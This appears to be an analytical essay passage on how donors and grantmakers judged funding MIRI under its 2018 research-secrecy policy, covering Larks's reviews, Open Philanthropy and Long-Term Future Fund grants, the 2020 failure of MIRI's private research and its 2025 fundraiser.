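Larks wrote the final decisions in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Larks began the 2018 and 2019 verdicts on MIRI with the same sentence, explaining that many years of donations had been motivated by MIRI's "highly non-replaceable and groundbreaking work", but "I cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". In 2018 Larks declined to donate even though Double Up Drive was offering to match donations with money that MIRI seemingly would not have received otherwise.

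That year Larks planned to give to CHAI, whose work was impressive in quality and volume, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that produced a lot on a very low budget. Larks also planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Paying afterwards avoids the risk of funding research that produces nothing useful, but the donor has to be able to see the research.

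In 2019 Larks again planned to give to CHAI and GCRI. Larks also added Ought, which studies how to break hard tasks into pieces that are easy to check, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects that individual donors would struggle to find. Larks did not state the size of any gift.

| Organisation | Spending in 2019 | Runway in years | Larks's plan in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
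| MIRI | $6m | 1.4 | No gift |
| CHAI | $2m | 2.2 | Gift |
| Ought | $1m | 0.7 | Gift |
| AI Impacts | about $316,000 | 0.8 | No gift |
| GCRI | $250,000 | 1.2 | Gift |

In 2018 Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves as reasons not to donate. The reserves cannot have been decisive, because CHAI had more runway than MIRI in both years (about 2 years to 1.5 in 2018, and 2.2 to 1.4 in 2019). In 2019 Larks acknowledged that CHAI's reserves made a gift less urgent, but wanted to give anyway because there were few opportunities to fund technical safety research. Larks's 2019 verdict on MIRI did not mention reserves.

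Larks had also changed how much runway counted as reasonable. The 2018 review treated twelve months as plenty, on the assumption that a charity with a year's money at the start of December could survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. A commenter objected that a charity with one fundraiser a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, whereas eighteen months would leave it at least half a year to recover from a bad campaign. Larks agreed that the 2018 approach was rather unfair, and used about eighteen months in 2019. By that standard, CHAI's reserves were excessive but MIRI's were not.

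MIRI's budget is harder to dismiss as a reason. Every research group that Larks chose in 2019 spent far less than MIRI, and a small gift may well achieve more at a small group. Still, Larks put the lack of disclosure first in both years and mentioned the budget only as an additional reason.

Larks made some allowance for missing work. GCRI published less in 2019, which it attributed partly to timing. Larks planned to give again but wanted to see more the next year. AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, had put most of its effort into work it had not yet published, and Larks decided to wait for the results. Larks could expect to read both organisations' missing work eventually, but MIRI had given no date for releasing its own.

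## How did other funders decide, and what was later learned about the unpublished work?

Larks thought that a funder with access to MIRI's research could vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy, the funder best placed to do this, had tried something similar in 2016 and come away unsure. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy recent results in agent foundations, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared the review of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

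The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and to Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and both wrote reviews. But no outside academic could check it, and Open Philanthropy expected to stay quite uncertain about it until there was a written version to study.

Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student would produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

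MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, a bad review was weak evidence against the research, but a donor had no practical way to check it either. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Bensinger pointed out that Open Philanthropy's review had left out the only paper MIRI had sent it that was written for academic readers. A critic still doubted that the gap in understanding could be so wide, since some people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before.

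Before MIRI adopted its secrecy policy, Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research closely. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving had little to do with the papers. It distrusted its own assessment, wanted more people working on AI risk, and gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early. It also thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had put into the review.

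### Dewey's estimate and the 2017 grant

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the core of agent foundations, the attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought the best argument for it was that engineers who don't know how an AI system ought to reason will make many design mistakes, and that even a small mistake in a very powerful system could be catastrophic. But he had found no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system, and few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the approach.

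Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Dewey considered whether researchers' lack of interest might be misleading. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed social and communication barriers. But he could point to a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously, and he had no comparable support for the rest of the agenda. Soares replied that basic theory often helps people choose the right tools, as probability theory does in machine learning.

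Dewey thought a 10 per cent chance was enough to justify continuing some of this research, especially since few other funders would pay for it. But he was ambivalent about paying MIRI to do more of it.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The critic from 2016 lost $1,000 to the researcher Carl Shulman, having bet at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would be no more favourable.

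By then logical induction was a public paper. The new research directions gave outside experts nothing similar to read.

### Open Philanthropy's grants after the policy

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, including money it added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains that a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers set the amount. The members read material from several grantees, discussed it and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals. If three members wanted to give a charity $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would get $3 million, even though two of them thought that was too much. Open Philanthropy preferred averaging to a majority vote because it left more room for individual judgement.

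The same committee settled on $7,703,750 for 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2020) calculated that this and the rest of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget. The 2017 grant had been worth $1.25 million a year.

Open Philanthropy explained these larger grants much more briefly, writing both times that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. Those write-ups were mainly about agent foundations, but MIRI was now spending much of its money on the new research directions. Open Philanthropy did not mention secrecy in explaining either grant, or say whether any committee member had seen unpublished work, so other donors had no way to know.

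Donors had a further reason not to treat Open Philanthropy's grants as an expert endorsement. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not giving the recipients as much oversight and vetting as it would have liked. It also warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half the $600,000 MIRI had assumed when it estimated its reserves for the 2019 fundraiser. MIRI did not explain the difference.

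### The Long-Term Future Fund and individual donors

In the summer of 2018, before the policy, the Long-Term Future Fund's departing manager, Nick Beckstead, recommended $488,994 for MIRI, according to the EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) write-up. Beckstead had also led Open Philanthropy's sceptical review in 2016. MIRI (2018) said the money was mainly for organisational improvements.

The Long-Term Future Fund's new managers gave MIRI $40,000 on 30 November 2018, eight days after MIRI announced its secrecy policy. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) write-up called MIRI's new research directions one promising approach and cited the post in which MIRI had explained both the research and the secrecy, but it did not discuss the secrecy. The managers had rushed the whole round to finish before the giving season, so they may not have had time to think much about the policy.

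Oliver Habryka gave far more detailed reasons for a $50,000 grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) write-up. He saw logical induction as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress, and he admired its recent hires, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. He also trusted MIRI's staff because they had worked on alignment when doing so brought them neither money nor status. He thought their odd decisions would often be right even when he could not see why.

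Habryka did not mention secrecy, but this argument could easily justify it. Its weakness is that it infers good judgement from integrity. People who ignore money and status to work on a problem are probably sincere, but they can still choose a method that doesn't work. Habryka also counted the support of other funders he trusted, including Open Philanthropy, in MIRI's favour. That support provided less independent evidence than it seemed to, because Open Philanthropy claimed to have investigated so little. He kept the grant small because MIRI was already well funded.

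The Long-Term Future Fund dealt with secrecy directly only in 2020, when it gave MIRI $100,000. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020) write-up, Helen Toner called MIRI hard to evaluate, partly because it kept much of its research private and partly because even its public work fitted no established discipline. She relied on the team's record, the quality of some recent hires and the fact that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted MIRI's decision theory paper. These were reasonable signs of ability, though none came from the private research.

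Another manager, Matt Wage, wrote in the same document that he supported Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, partly because it published its results often. He expected this to show fairly clearly whether the research was good, and to help the community learn sooner if it should stop funding the work. The fund could not expect to judge MIRI's private work in this way.

| Grant | Amount | Stated basis | Discussed secrecy? |
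|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, November 2018 | $40,000 | Promising research directions; productive uses for more money | No |
| Open Philanthropy, 2019 | $2,652,500 | Earlier write-ups; committee's votes | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | $50,000 | Past results; staff's integrity and skill; other funders | No |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | $7,703,750 | Earlier write-ups; committee's votes | No |
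| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2020 | $100,000 | Team's record; recent hires; journal acceptance | Yes, as a difficulty |

Individual donors also differed in how much they needed to see. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, first gave to MIRI in 2016, partly because he thought it was putting more emphasis on explaining its work well. The 2018 policy weakened that reason. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants accepted MIRI's secrecy because MIRI had explained it in detail and had already earned some trust.

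### What became of the private research

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it began in 2017 had made limited progress, and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. A year earlier, Soares had told donors to expect exciting results reasonably soon. He now wrote that the private work he had been most excited about had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

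The outcome fits Larks's suspicion that MIRI might have had little worth publishing better than it fits the hope of a hidden breakthrough, but it does not show that supporting MIRI was a mistake. Suppose one donor in 2018 had put the research's chance of success at 10 per cent, Dewey's figure for agent foundations, and another had put it at 1 per cent. Their estimates imply a 90 and 99 per cent chance of failure respectively, so the failure favours the second donor's estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

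Whether it was reasonable to fund MIRI's unpublished work depends on what funders knew at the time. MIRI had warned them in 2018 that the case for the work was mostly abstract. A donor with good independent grounds for trusting Soares and Yudkowsky could sensibly have taken the risk. Most donors had little basis for telling a 10 per cent chance of success from a 1 per cent chance, and the larger funders' published reasons did not help them much. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant is the hardest to assess, because it followed Soares's report of slow progress and came with hardly any explanation. It was general support, so it also paid for MIRI's public research and training programmes.

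Soares had compared MIRI's results to Faraday's notes, but nothing like Maxwell's equations followed. Open discussion might have exposed the problems sooner, and other researchers could have learned from a detailed account of what went wrong. MIRI announced the failure but did not publish the research behind it. Secrecy may still have saved the team time, and it may have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, since an idea that fails as alignment research could still make AI more capable. Outsiders cannot check either possibility.

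MIRI continued to produce public research during this period, and in its summary of 2020 it highlighted two pieces of work in the agent foundations tradition. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a mathematical way to describe the boundary between an agent and its world. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that cannot model their world exactly.

But published research could still be overlooked. A reader of Larks's 2021 review pointed out that Larks had left out infra-Bayesianism two years running, and Larks conceded that it probably belonged under MIRI. Larks also warned readers that year to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review. Larks could not disclose all the conflicts, so readers had to trust the review without knowing what they were.

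### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI next asked the public for money in December 2025. By then it had shifted its emphasis from alignment research to communication and policy, and wanted governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the argument in a book published that September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Donors could read the book and MIRI's policy proposals and judge the reasoning, but it was harder to tell whether this work was changing any government's plans.

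MIRI set a goal of $6 million. Donors gave $1,802,437, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money. These add up to $3,402,437, though MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437. More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on 31 December.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true only if matching funds are included. The 2017 fundraiser raised about $2.2 million without the $300,000 match from the poker players. Donors gave more than three times as much of their own money in 2025 as in 2019. About 350 people contributed, of whom 195 were new donors and 155 had given before. The previous donors gave 62 per cent of the money.

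Greater openness may have helped, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because by 2025 far more people were worried about AI and MIRI was offering them a different programme.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to bring the fundraiser to its goal. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave $10 million. The two gifts totaled almost four times what the public campaign raised, and together with the campaign they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.
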